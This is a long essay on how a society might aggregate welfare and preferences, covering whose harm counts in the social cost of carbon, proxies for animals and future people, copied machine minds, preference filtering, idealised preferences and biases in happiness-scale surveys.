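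American agencies have gone back and forth on whether to count climate harm outside the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes. In 2010 the Obama administration counted harm worldwide and estimated the cost of a ton emitted in 2030 at $50. The first Trump administration counted only domestic harm, and a 2019 rule on power plants used values between $1 and $8. Under the Biden administration, agencies went back to counting worldwide harm, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost of a ton emitted in 2030 at between $140 and $380. The choice of whose harm to count does not explain the whole difference, because the estimates also used different methods, different years' dollars and different discount rates for future harm.

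An analyst who includes future people but uses a high discount rate can give them little more weight than one who leaves them out. At 7 per cent, one of the two default rates in the government's 2003 guidance, a harm of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $1.15 today. At 2 per cent, the rate that the 2023 guidance recommended for long-term effects, it counts as about $138. Some reasons for discounting don't depend on caring less about later people, such as the expectation that they will be richer.

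Supporters of worldwide counting also appeal to national self-interest. They say that climate damage abroad harms Americans too, and that other countries may cut their emissions in return. Suppose there are ten countries like the one in the example, and every ton emitted anywhere does $10 of harm in each. A country that prevents a ton alone pays $30 and avoids only $10 of harm to itself. If all ten prevent a ton, each pays $30 and avoids $100 of harm. A selfish government could have good reason to use the worldwide figure, provided that enough others do the same. Opponents doubt that enough others will, and think federal analysis should focus on Americans.

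In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the earlier estimates by executive order. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, then issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as much as a statute requires, and to count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. If the courts required an agency to quantify emissions, it was still not to put a money value on the damage. Clark expected cases that call for a money value to be "few to none".

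The EPA followed this approach when it proposed repealing limits on power plant emissions in June 2025. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the agency's analysis put no monetary value on the climate damage. On 14 September 2026, the EPA ended most of the Biden-era limits and proposed to rescind all its greenhouse gas rules for the power sector, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA scraps power plant emissions limits in sweeping rollback* (2026).

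Clark's guidance removes foreigners from the profile by counting only domestic effects, and it removes everyone, including Americans, from the climate part of the calculation by refusing to put a price on climate damage. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* points out that the EPA also ignored the effect on local air quality when it repealed its vehicle standards. A later article in the same series estimates that repealing the power plant standards loses health benefits worth more than twice the savings the EPA claimed. Resources for the Future expects the illness and deaths to be concentrated in the Midwest and East of the United States, so someone who cares only about Americans has reason to object.

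Clark's justification was that the uncertainties are too great for a money value to mean anything. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an economist who worked on the Biden estimates largely agrees about the number but draws a different conclusion. People buy life insurance without knowing exactly how their deaths would affect others, and a harm that nobody can price may still be enormous. He adds that the Biden figure summed what each person would pay to avoid damage, which undervalues people with little money. A poor farmer abroad could therefore belong to the profile and still count for less than a rich one who stood to lose the same harvest.

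### Speaking for those who cannot

The baby, the cow and the person born in 2150 can enter the profile only if someone else supplies their entries. Baum calls this *measurement by proxy*, in which someone who is available describes what someone unavailable would say. He compares it to giving a trusted associate your vote when you can't attend a meeting. But unlike the absent voter, the cow can't choose its proxy or complain if the proxy does the job badly.

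A vet can observe that a cow limps and eats less than usual. To assign the cow a utility, she must judge how bad the limp feels and whether a cramped stall would be worse, and she can't measure either with an instrument. The farmer may know the cow better, but he would have to pay for a larger stall, which could bias his judgment. An activist with no money at stake may assign a huge loss to slaughter because she thinks killing animals is wrong, which is her moral view rather than a fact about how the cow feels.

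Proxies also change how errors add up. If a thousand people rate their own pain, many of the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If one person rates the pain of a thousand hens and puts each rating two points too high, the total is 2,000 points too high. The council could appoint several proxies with opposed interests and compare their answers. Wide disagreement would show that much of the result depended on the choice of proxy, though proxies might also agree only because they shared a prejudice.

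Proxies for moral views raise a different problem from proxies for welfare. A cow has no view about what the town ought to do, so someone who casts "the cow's vote" is either estimating the cow's welfare or casting a second vote for their own view. Future people will have moral views, and Arrhenius expects them to be as politically competent as we are, but we don't know what those views will be. Anyone who guesses will be tempted to assume that future people agree with her. An AI's moral views might be easier to identify, since Baum thinks it may be possible to infer them from its source code. Its feelings, if it has any, could be much harder to infer.

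### Members that anyone can copy

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults gives standing to a conscious machine, and the machine's owner makes 2,000 copies of it. If each copy has a vote, the copies win every election in which they agree. Baum sees injustice in both denying and granting them votes. Denying them votes merely because they would win resembles apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority, but granting them votes could give them control of everything. He argues that only machines could both outnumber us, as bacteria already do, and have minds at least as sophisticated as ours.

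How to count copies depends on which of the two forms of standing is at issue. If the council is collecting moral views, 2,000 copies that reach the same answer because they run the same code give it no more evidence than one copy would. It can reasonably count them as one voice, and give them more weight as their experiences and opinions diverge. But if each copy really can suffer, each copy's pain counts in full, just as each identical twin's pain does.

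Another reply is to cap the machines' share of the votes at, say, a tenth, however many machines there are. The United States Senate does something similar for states, each of which has two senators whatever its population. A cap removes the incentive to make copies in order to win votes, but it works badly for weighing welfare. If the total weight were fixed, doubling the number of machines would halve the weight of each one's pain, even though the pain was just as bad.

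The council might instead weight members by how sophisticated their minds are, which is a common reason for giving animals less weight than humans. Baum points out that the same reasoning would give humans less weight than a more sophisticated machine. Large numbers of machines could also count for a lot even if the council doubts that they feel anything. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they do, and multiplies their welfare by that chance, a million machines count for as much as 10,000 people with the same stakes. It may be easier to limit copying than to find a fair weight for the copies afterwards.

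### Minds that overlap

Bentham's rule, "each to count for one", assumes that we can tell where one member ends and the next begins. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, doubts this. He imagines the people of China telephoning each other in a pattern that reproduces the workings of a brain. If a mind is just the right pattern of processing, the whole population has a collective mind, and the citizens are still conscious too. We could count the collective as one more member. But suppose that one citizen's calls hardly matter. Then everyone except her also forms a working brain, and it is unclear whether that makes a second collective mind. If there are twenty such citizens, and the pattern still works whichever of them we leave out, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, overlapping candidates for a collective mind.

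Tomasik finds problems with each obvious solution. Counting only the smallest minds ignores the collective, and counting only the largest ignores the citizens. Looking for the smallest system that produces each kind of feeling is more promising, but it requires a list of those kinds, which might omit some that matter. For now he counts whatever looks like a distinct individual at each level and weights it by how sentient it seems, though he admits this is crude. Many people would avoid the problem by denying that the telephone network feels anything.

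Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue that seems to carry sensations between their brains. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana does not, and their family once noticed Tatiana trying to scrape it off her tongue when she wasn't eating any. The twins may have had two similar experiences or shared one. If they can share a pain, we have to decide whether to count it once, because there is one pain, or twice, because it hurts two people.

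Counting states rather than subjects handles the million overlapping minds well, because they would share nearly all their feelings and each shared feeling would count only once. But it seems unfair to the twins, because it could give the only dose of painkiller to a pair of strangers in milder pain. One reply is that much of what makes pain bad is a person's reaction to it, rather than the sensation itself. Suppose the shared sensation has a value of −2, and each twin's own fear and distress about it adds −8. Counting subjects gives −20 and counting states gives −18, so the twins lose little. If the shared part were −9 and each twin's own part only −1, the totals would be −20 and −11. The methods differ much only when two minds share most of what they feel, and then it is less obvious that there are two members to treat fairly.

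Counting states fits best with a mental-state account, where the total is already made up of experiences. It is harder to combine with life satisfaction, because a judgement about a whole life requires somebody whose life it is. A council that gives priority to its worst-off member also has to know which experiences belong to the same person.

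## Preferences a society might refuse to count

Suppose Ben ranks the clinic last only because he can't stand Ana and knows how much she wants it. Without the grudge he would rank it second. His stated ranking gave the town a three-way tie, but the clinic wins if the council uses the ranking he would have without the grudge. The profile still includes a full ranking for Ben, but the council has refused to count one of his reasons.

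*Preference filtering*, which some writers call "laundering", means removing or correcting some of a person's preferences before aggregation. Ben's grudge is an easy case, but philosophers have proposed filtering several kinds of preference that are much harder to judge.

### Sadists, spectators and envy

In an essay collected by Sen and Williams (1982) in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi argued that a society's ranking should leave out antisocial preferences such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He thought utilitarians count other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will. He would therefore exclude the hostile part of a sadist's personality from the moral community while keeping the sadist himself as a member.

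Sen and Williams doubt that anyone can define this filter in neutral terms. Someone who wants to get a job wants the other candidates not to get it, but she need not be malicious. A rule against preferences that oppose other people's preferences would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that the motive for the exclusion is simply moral.

They also see a mathematical problem. Harsanyi takes utilities, such as the commuter's 0.8 for the bus, from choices between gambles, and those choices reflect everything a person cares about. If the commuter likes the bus partly because it blocks her neighbour's drive, the council can't tell from her choices what the number would be without the spite and would have to guess.

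R. M. Hare, another contributor to the collection, was reluctant to exclude any preference. He would weigh a sadist's desire by its strength alone, but he expected it to be outweighed, because the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can find substitute pleasures or even be cured, and indulging them has terrible side effects. Hare accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it would cause, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire. He also thought our horror at this conclusion proves little, because ordinary moral principles are meant for situations people are likely to meet.

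Hare's defence works well for a single sadist. If the victim loses 50 and the sadist gains 5, the council needs no filter to protect the victim. But eleven spectators who gain 5 each outweigh the victim's loss, and Roman arenas drew far larger crowds. Hare could also count the fear and brutality that such shows spread, which might make the total harm exceed the pleasure again. Even so, the victim's safety would depend on the size of the crowd, which makes no difference under Harsanyi's filter.

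Hare argues for economic equality partly on the ground that inequality makes people envious and resentful, which is bad for everyone. A council that ignored envy altogether would lose this argument. If it thinks feelings matter, it could ignore an envious man's wish that his neighbour's car be stolen and still count the misery his envy causes him. Resentment is harder to deal with. A woman who resents earning less than the men working beside her may have a just complaint, and the council needs a view about fair pay to tell her apart from someone who is merely bitter.

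Counting every preference also relies on a moral judgment. Hare said his method followed from the logic of moral language. Reviewing Hare's book *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel replied that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition" into the analysis, that people ought not to prefer their own lesser good to somebody else's greater good. Counting the sadist's pleasure at full strength is one way to apply that intuition, and people can reject it without making a logical mistake.

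### Wishes about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader category, *external preferences*, which are about what other people get. A *personal preference* is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer's enjoyment is supported by his admirers' preferences as well as his own. Dworkin regarded this as double counting. Similarly, healthy racists may want scarce medicine to go to white patients rather than to black patients who need it more. If the town counts this preference, a black patient's treatment depends partly on what other people think of him, and he no longer counts equally with everyone else.

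The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting the admirers' preferences doesn't count anyone twice. Each citizen has one preference and the town counts it once, so ignoring the admirers would give them less say than the swimmers.

Whether Dworkin is right depends on what the profile is for. If it records welfare, including the admirers' wish counts the swimmers' gain twice, just as including Chloe's wish counted her children's gain twice. If it records views about what the town ought to do, nearly all of those views are external, so his filter would remove nearly all of them.

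Dworkin himself doubted that a filter would always work. *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* (Riley, 2008) explains that Dworkin thought the personal and external parts of a preference are sometimes impossible to separate. A white man who wants white neighbours has a preference about his own surroundings, but that preference is also prejudiced. Dworkin therefore wanted rights that majority preferences could not override. Harsanyi accepted that the parts may be inseparable and proposed excluding some choices whose content makes them morally impermissible. Riley doubts that utilitarians can do this consistently while treating all satisfactions as the same in kind.

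### Two readers and one book

External preferences can cause trouble even when nobody adds up preferences. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) started with the idea that some matters are a person's own business. For example, whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if a majority would like to decide it. He turned this idea into a very weak condition, which requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

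His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (*a*), Lewd reads it (*b*) or nobody does (*c*). Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more, so he ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd, so he ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. The society can then reason as follows:

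1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers *c* to *a*, so *c* is better than *a*.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers *b* to *c*, so *b* is better than *c*.
3. Both of them prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* is better than *b*.

The ranking is circular because *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. The third step uses the *Pareto principle*, which says that one option is better for society than another if everyone prefers it. Sen proved that no procedure can satisfy both this principle and his condition on personal freedom for every possible set of rankings. List (2004) found that a version of the problem also affects Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*

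Suppose the society ignores each man's preferences about what the other reads. Lewd still prefers reading the book to not reading it, so he puts *b* first and is indifferent between *a* and *c*. Prude still prefers not to read it, so he puts *a* last and is indifferent between *b* and *c*. The first two steps still hold, but the third fails because both men now prefer *b* to *a*. The social ordering is *b*, *c*, *a*, so Lewd reads the book.

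Lewd and Prude would both rather Prude read the book, but the filter has reversed that comparison. Sen and Williams suggest instead leaving people's preferences as they are and giving up the Pareto principle in cases like this. If rights matter in themselves, or affect how much a desire should count, unanimous agreement need not settle the question. Under either response, the society must refuse Lewd and Prude something they both want, but the second does not treat them as if they wanted something else.

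Filtering also can't resolve every conflict of this kind. Allan Gibbard pointed out in the 1970s that people's rights can clash even without the Pareto principle. Suppose two neighbours each choose the colour of their own walls, and one wants the colours to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever colours they have, one neighbour would prefer to repaint. Each neighbour's preference is about their own walls, but it also depends on the colour of the other's.

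### The wrong medicine

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for drug B, although only drug A would work. Harsanyi would count Ron's *informed preference*, which is what Ron would want if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. This seems right, because Ron wants the drug only to get well. Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him, so only something else that Ron wants can justify correcting his choice.

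The same test can give different answers for people in similar situations. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without his drug, Harsanyi counts him as wanting to quit, even on days when he gives in. If a dying patient decides after careful thought to keep taking an addictive painkiller, Harsanyi counts him as wanting the painkiller. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather suffer than be unable to think clearly, and Harsanyi would respect that preference. Harsanyi would ignore compulsions, such as a neurotic's constant handwashing, and tastes that people have talked themselves into because those tastes are fashionable.

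Sen and Williams object that utilitarianism was supposed to give people what they want. If a society satisfies what people would want rather than what they do want, its members could remain dissatisfied with every correct decision. Ron will probably be pleased when he recovers. But Tomasik mentions a man who wants lower taxes, though he would be better off in a society with higher ones. He might resent the higher taxes for the rest of his life.

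If the man thinks that his taxes pay for nothing he uses, he has made a factual error like Ron's. But if he knows what they pay for and would still rather keep the money, he may care about different things from the person correcting him, who may call this a mistake too. Sen and Williams point out that most utilitarians regard other moral outlooks as confused. A filter that removed every preference based on confusion could therefore remove every preference that came from a non-utilitarian outlook, and the society would seem to agree on utilitarianism.

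### Learning to want less

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster took the fable as the model for *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously scaling down their wants to fit what they can get. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good society if a lack of options has shaped those wants. A government could score well on that test by keeping people's hopes low.

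Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who prefers the country while she lives there, and the city once she has moved, has probably adapted to each. If she has lived in both and still prefers the country wherever she is, she has probably learned something about herself. He also distinguished adaptation from training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, because people who do this choose to change their wants.

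In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a real woman who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Jayamma earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but she did not think this was wrong or that she could change it. Sen and Williams similarly argue that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have had too little experience of it to want it.

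Jayamma's problem is that she wants too little, so removing her preference would not help her. Suppose equal pay would cost the kiln's owner 3, and Jayamma, who expects nothing better, values it at 1. If the council deletes her answer, she has even less weight. To help her, it must enter a number she never gave, such as the 8 that a woman used to equal pay might give. Sen and Nussbaum would instead look at people's *capabilities*, what they are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education or moving about freely. But this approach no longer uses preferences to measure how well someone's life is going.

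Critics find it insulting to tell poor women that they don't know their own minds. Jayamma might have thought the pay unfair and kept quiet to protect her job. Contentment with less is also sometimes real, since people who become disabled may find other things to enjoy. A council could respond by asking Jayamma what she would want if complaining were safe and better jobs were open to women. Her answer would often show whether she was content or keeping quiet to protect herself. The same question would reveal much less about a woman who had adapted so thoroughly that she could no longer imagine those conditions.

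### Champagne and cameras

People with expensive tastes pose the opposite problem, because they need a lot to be satisfied. In a 1981 essay on equality, Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste in a society that tries to make everyone equally well off. Suppose most people need £5 of beer to enjoy an evening, while Louis now needs £50 of champagne to enjoy his as much. To keep him as well off as the others, the society must give him ten times as much money for drinks. Dworkin thought this plainly unfair, and concluded that people should get fair shares of resources and pay for their tastes out of those.

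A society that maximises the total would instead spend its £50 on beer, because the money would buy ten beer drinkers an evening worth 100 in all, but would buy Louis only one evening worth 10. The case for a filter therefore depends on how the council plans to use the numbers.

It also depends on a view of fairness. Dworkin argued that we should judge how successful a person's life is by what he can reasonably regret about it, and Louis can't reasonably regret having only his fair share. As Sen and Williams note, Dworkin's point was that "reasonable regret" already involves ideas of fairness. So the council would need to know what a fair share is before it could measure how well off Louis is.

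G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place. He agreed that society owes Louis nothing extra, but only because Louis chose to acquire his taste. Cohen compared Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, unlike Fred, who loves fishing and can afford to fish. Paul never chose to love photography and can't make himself enjoy fishing, so his life goes worse through no fault of his own, and Cohen would subsidise his camera. Dworkin answered that people identify with their tastes and don't think of them as bad luck. Cohen responded that Paul can be glad he loves photography and still think it bad luck that cameras cost so much. That seems a good reply, though the council would still have the difficult job of finding out which tastes people chose.

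### Goodin's case for laundering

Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends filtering in general. It contrasts filters on the preferences that go into a decision with filters on the decisions that come out, such as constitutional rights. Rights alone would still let some hateful preferences count. For example, a right of residence can stop a town from expelling a family it hates, but the same hatred can still affect which street gets the bus stop.

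One of Goodin's arguments resembles Tomasik's reply about addicts. If a smoker wishes she had no craving, a council that ignores the craving is following her own judgement. Goodin also argued that we count people's preferences because we respect people. Respect gives us no reason to count a preference for humiliating someone, since satisfying it would deny that person the same respect.

The obvious objection to filtering preferences is that it brings back the moral theory that aggregation was meant to replace. A council that filters preferences before adding them up has to decide which ways of life are good, a decision it could avoid by counting every preference. If it removed every preference it disapproved of, the result would always appear to show that the public agreed with it, even if most people didn't.

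Goodin has a good answer in the smoker's case, because the standard is her own. His argument from respect needs a moral premise, but so does counting preferences at all. The charge is stronger when the filter relies on a standard that the person rejects or that the council can't check with her. So it is a weak objection to giving Ron the right drug, but a serious one to filling in Jayamma's 8.

### What people would want on reflection

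A society could count what its members would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully, instead of making a separate filter for each kind of defect. Philosophers call these hypothetical wants *idealised preferences*. Even Hare, who would not exclude a sadist's desires, counted only what people would desire if they were "fully informed and unconfused".

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea much further in 2004 with *coherent extrapolated volition*. He thought that the programmers of an artificial intelligence powerful enough to take over the world deserved no more say in its goals than anyone else. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Stronger and clearer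 wishes would count for more, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

Supporters of using idealised preferences hope reflection will remove the contradictions in what people want. Baum objects that it may also lead people to conclusions that look much worse than their original views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them. Benatar concludes having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people start out wanting that, and Benatar probably didn't either. If careful thought led most people to his conclusion, a machine that followed their idealised preferences might try to end the human race.

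One reply is that common sense may be wrong. Most people once accepted slavery, and those who thought harder about it often came to reject it. The fact that people's earlier selves would have disapproved of their new views doesn't show that reflection makes views worse. But we can't assume that reflection makes them better either, and Baum says that perhaps nobody yet knows whether cases like Benatar's are rare. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, so it offers some protection against a lone philosopher, but none if nearly everyone would come to agree with him.

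The result may also depend on how people reflect. Yudkowsky wanted people to develop together rather than each alone "in a padded cell", because he thought being with others would make them nicer. Baum answers that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, while much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Designers would have to decide how long the reflection should last and what to do about any remaining contradictions. Suppose Ben would favour the clinic after a day's thought, the garden after a month of talking to his neighbours and the rehearsal rooms after a year on his own. Each would be his idealised preference under some procedure, and the council could not choose between the procedures by asking what Ben would want on reflection.

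Tomasik finds this troubling, but he would still rather pick a plausible procedure than give up on idealisation. That is reasonable when the plausible procedures agree, as they surely would about Ron's medicine, but when they disagree, whoever chooses the procedure also decides the result.

Finding out what people would want also takes a lot of research. Sen and Williams argue that a society would need institutions to do it, and that those institutions would change what people want. A council that interviewed Ben every week about his deeper wishes might give him new ones.

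## How culture and life history change what people report

Suppose the council gives up on Ben's deeper wishes and asks every adult in town how satisfied they are with their life, from 0 to 10. The average is 7 on Ana's street and 6 on Ben's. People on Ben's street may be less satisfied, or they may be just as satisfied but give lower numbers, perhaps because many of them grew up in places where only a boastful person would claim a 9.

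The economist Andrew Oswald used the term *reporting function* for the link between what a person feels and the number she reports. Two averages can differ because feelings differ, because reporting functions differ, or both, and the averages can't show which. If everyone in Ben's street is as satisfied as people in Ana's street but reports a number one point lower, the council receives the same forms as it would if Ben's street really were a point less satisfied. Surveying more people would make the averages more precise, but it wouldn't show why they differ.

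Differences in how people use happiness scales affect some famous comparisons. According to *A Happy Probability* (2024), the World Happiness Report's 2023 ranking, which put Finland first at 7.8 out of 10, depends on a 10 meaning the same to a Finn as to an American. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that American women's reported happiness fell relative to men's between 1972 and 2006, despite women's progress in those years. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, find it equally plausible that women came to expect more and so needed more before they would call themselves happy.

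We can't distinguish between these explanations using Stevenson and Wolfers's data. The survey offered three answers: "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Since the three percentages add up to 100, each group has only two independent numbers. If happiness follows a bell curve, and men and women draw the lines between the answers in the same places, those two numbers are just enough to work out the curve's centre and spread. Checking whether men and women do draw the lines in the same places would require a third number.

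### Pass marks and round numbers

Psychologists use the term *response styles* for habits of answering that don't depend on what the question is about. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) lists the four most studied: giving high ratings, giving low ratings, choosing the extremes and choosing the middle. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied another, rounding to salient numbers such as 5 and 10. Education predicts who rounds, and income does too, but less strongly. A woman who rounds 8 up to 10 will look more satisfied than a neighbour who feels the same and says 8. Barrington-Leigh thinks rounding helps explain why education had seemed to add little to people's satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers allowed for income.

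Schools may teach some of these habits. Benjamin and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez, who found that countries' average well-being scores are related to the pass marks in their schools. Someone who needed 5 out of 10 to pass may see a 6 as respectable, while someone who needed a 7 may see it as a failure.

Bond and Lang looked for differences in standards between countries using the World Values Survey, which asked people in 59 countries between 2010 and 2014 whether they were very happy, rather happy, not very happy or not at all happy. The fourth answer gave them a number that the American survey lacks, so they could set the lowest two boundaries between answers at 0 and 1 in every country and estimate how much higher the boundary for "very happy" was. That boundary varied a great deal between countries. Of the five countries that seemed happiest, three were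 among the ten with the lowest boundary for "very happy". Qatar seemed eighth happiest and had the second-highest boundary.

This method puts the first two boundaries at the same points everywhere, so it can detect only when a country's boundary for "very happy" is out of line with its other two. If people in one country lowered all three boundaries equally, the method would just make them look happier. It could therefore miss the difference that would most distort a ranking. Translation could easily cause such a difference, since the phrase for "very happy" may be stronger in one language than in another. The same doubt applies to surveys that compare countries' moral judgements, including judgements about machines.

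### Getting used to misfortune

A person's standards can also change during her life. In 2008, Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people's happiness recovered substantially but incompletely after disability. They argued that people had misread a small 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, which is often cited to support the common belief that those who become disabled are soon about as happy as before. The 29 paralysed accident victims in that study rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group.

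Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for fifteen years. People who lost a spouse became less satisfied and then, on average, moved back towards their earlier level, though those who reacted most strongly were still far from it years later. People who lost a job also partly recovered, but on average remained less satisfied than before, even after finding work again.

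Such findings can mean two things. A man who reports a 7 before an accident and a 7 five years after it may feel as good as he used to. Or he may feel worse, and now count as a good day what he would once have called a tolerable one. If the council counts feelings and is deciding whether to build ramps, the first explanation suggests that he has lost little and the second that he has lost a lot. (Whether it should count wants that have adapted, like Jayamma's, is a separate question.)

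Bond and Lang found some evidence that people's standards fall when they become disabled. They used a British survey that asked people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7, and compared the answers that people who became disabled during the survey gave in their disabled years and in their other years. Again assuming bell curves, they estimated that people needed less satisfaction to choose the highest answers in the years when they were disabled. They conclude that surveys probably understate the harm of disability and overstate how far people adapt to it. They had too few long-term cases to follow individuals through many years of disability, so their result doesn't show how much of any one person's recovery is due to lower standards.

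### Rating the same stranger

One way to detect different standards is to use an *anchoring vignette*, a short description of a fictional person whose life people rate on the same scale as their own. Suppose the council describes Maria, who has a steady job, a bad back and few friends. Ana and Ben both rate their own lives at 6, but Ana rates Maria's at 4 and Ben rates it at 7. If both imagine the same life when they read about Maria, and both judge her by the standard they use for themselves, Ana is more satisfied than Ben, because she puts herself above Maria and he puts himself below her.

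Gary King and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2004, showed that it can reverse a comparison. Chinese respondents reported having more say in their government than Mexican respondents did. But they also rated the fictional citizens more generously, and when the researchers corrected for this, the Chinese ratings were lower than the Mexican ones.

The economist Angus Deaton objected that people may not be rating the same stranger. Some readers feel more sympathy than others, and readers fill in the missing details from their own lives. If Ben has few friends and has never minded, he may picture Maria as contented. He would then have given her a 7 because of how he pictured her, not because his standard is generous, and the correction would wrongly lower his own score.

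### What ordered answers leave open

Even if everybody had the same reporting function, averages could still mislead, because answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" form only an ordinal scale. Suppose two groups choose from three answers, where 3 is the happiest:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group G | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
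| Group H | 55% | 0% | 45% | 1.9 | 2.35 |

Both scorings keep the answers in the right order, but G leads on the first and H leads on the second. H leads whenever the step from 2 to 3 is more than 55/45 (about 1.22) times the step from 1 to 2. The answers don't show how large the steps are.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this affects almost every comparison of average happiness. Without further assumptions, we can be sure that group A is at least as happy on average as group B only if three conditions are met, which would be very unusual. First, nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, since anyone who did could be unhappy without limit. Second, nobody in B chooses the highest, since they could likewise be happy without limit. Third, the share of A choosing the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle one, since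 people who choose the middle answer could be anywhere within its range. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on age, marriage and children, and never found two groups that met these conditions.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. If the two curves have exactly the same spread, the group with the higher average stays ahead however we stretch the scale. If the spreads differ, some stretch will reverse the order. For example, we can replace each person's happiness *x* by e^(*cx*), where a larger *c* gives more weight to differences at the top. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has an average of

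exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

so a larger variance now raises the average. In British data, married men had a mean of 5.395 and a variance of 4.970, and men who had never married had a mean of 5.264 and a variance of 5.788. The two averages are equal when *c* = 2(5.395 − 5.264)/(5.788 − 4.970), which is about 0.32. Any larger *c* makes the single men happier on average. Bond and Lang consider this a modest stretch, since it would leave happiness less skewed than American incomes are.

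Stretching the bottom of the scale instead counts against groups with a wide spread. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries under one of Bond and Lang's stretches of the top, and last under an equally strong stretch of the bottom. Uzbekistan stays between second and eighth, and Iraq stays in the bottom ten. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the bottom amounts to giving more weight to the least happy people. The council could use this scoring because it thinks the gap between miserable and middling is large, or because it thinks the miserable deserve priority, and it should say which.

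Some of the reversals depend on assumptions about how people who gave the same answer differ, rather than on the scoring. An American experiment called Moving to Opportunity randomly gave some families in poor areas vouchers to move to areas with less poverty. Years later, 26 per cent of those who used the vouchers said they were very happy, compared with 24 per cent of similar families without vouchers, and 17 per cent said they were not too happy, compared with 29 per cent. Because the movers gave more of the highest answers and fewer of the lowest, their average happiness is higher under any scoring that keeps the answers in order. To reverse the result, Bond and Lang have to suppose that people who gave the same answer differed in happiness, and that some of those without vouchers were extremely happy. That is possible, but it is a weaker reason for doubt than the one about groups G and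 H.

### People who leave, and people with sliders

People's satisfaction ratings do predict how they later act. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia to study four events: moving house, leaving a partner, changing jobs and going into hospital. They predicted each event in each country twice, once from a single satisfaction rating given the year before and once from a set of facts such as income, education and marital status. The single rating did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. For moving house in Germany, the model using the rating explained 9.1 per cent of the variation, against 8.9 per cent for the model using the facts. The chance of leaving also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose.

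People who picked numbers at random could not produce this pattern. But the predictions compare each person with herself in other years, so they would work just as well if some people always gave lower numbers than others who felt the same. They are good evidence that a fall from 8 to 6 means something to the person who reports it, but much weaker evidence that one person's 8 matches another's. Inferring from the straight line that the steps on the scale are equal also requires assuming that equal changes in feeling have equal effects on the chance of leaving. Kaiser added in INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour* that nobody knows yet whether the results hold in poorer countries.

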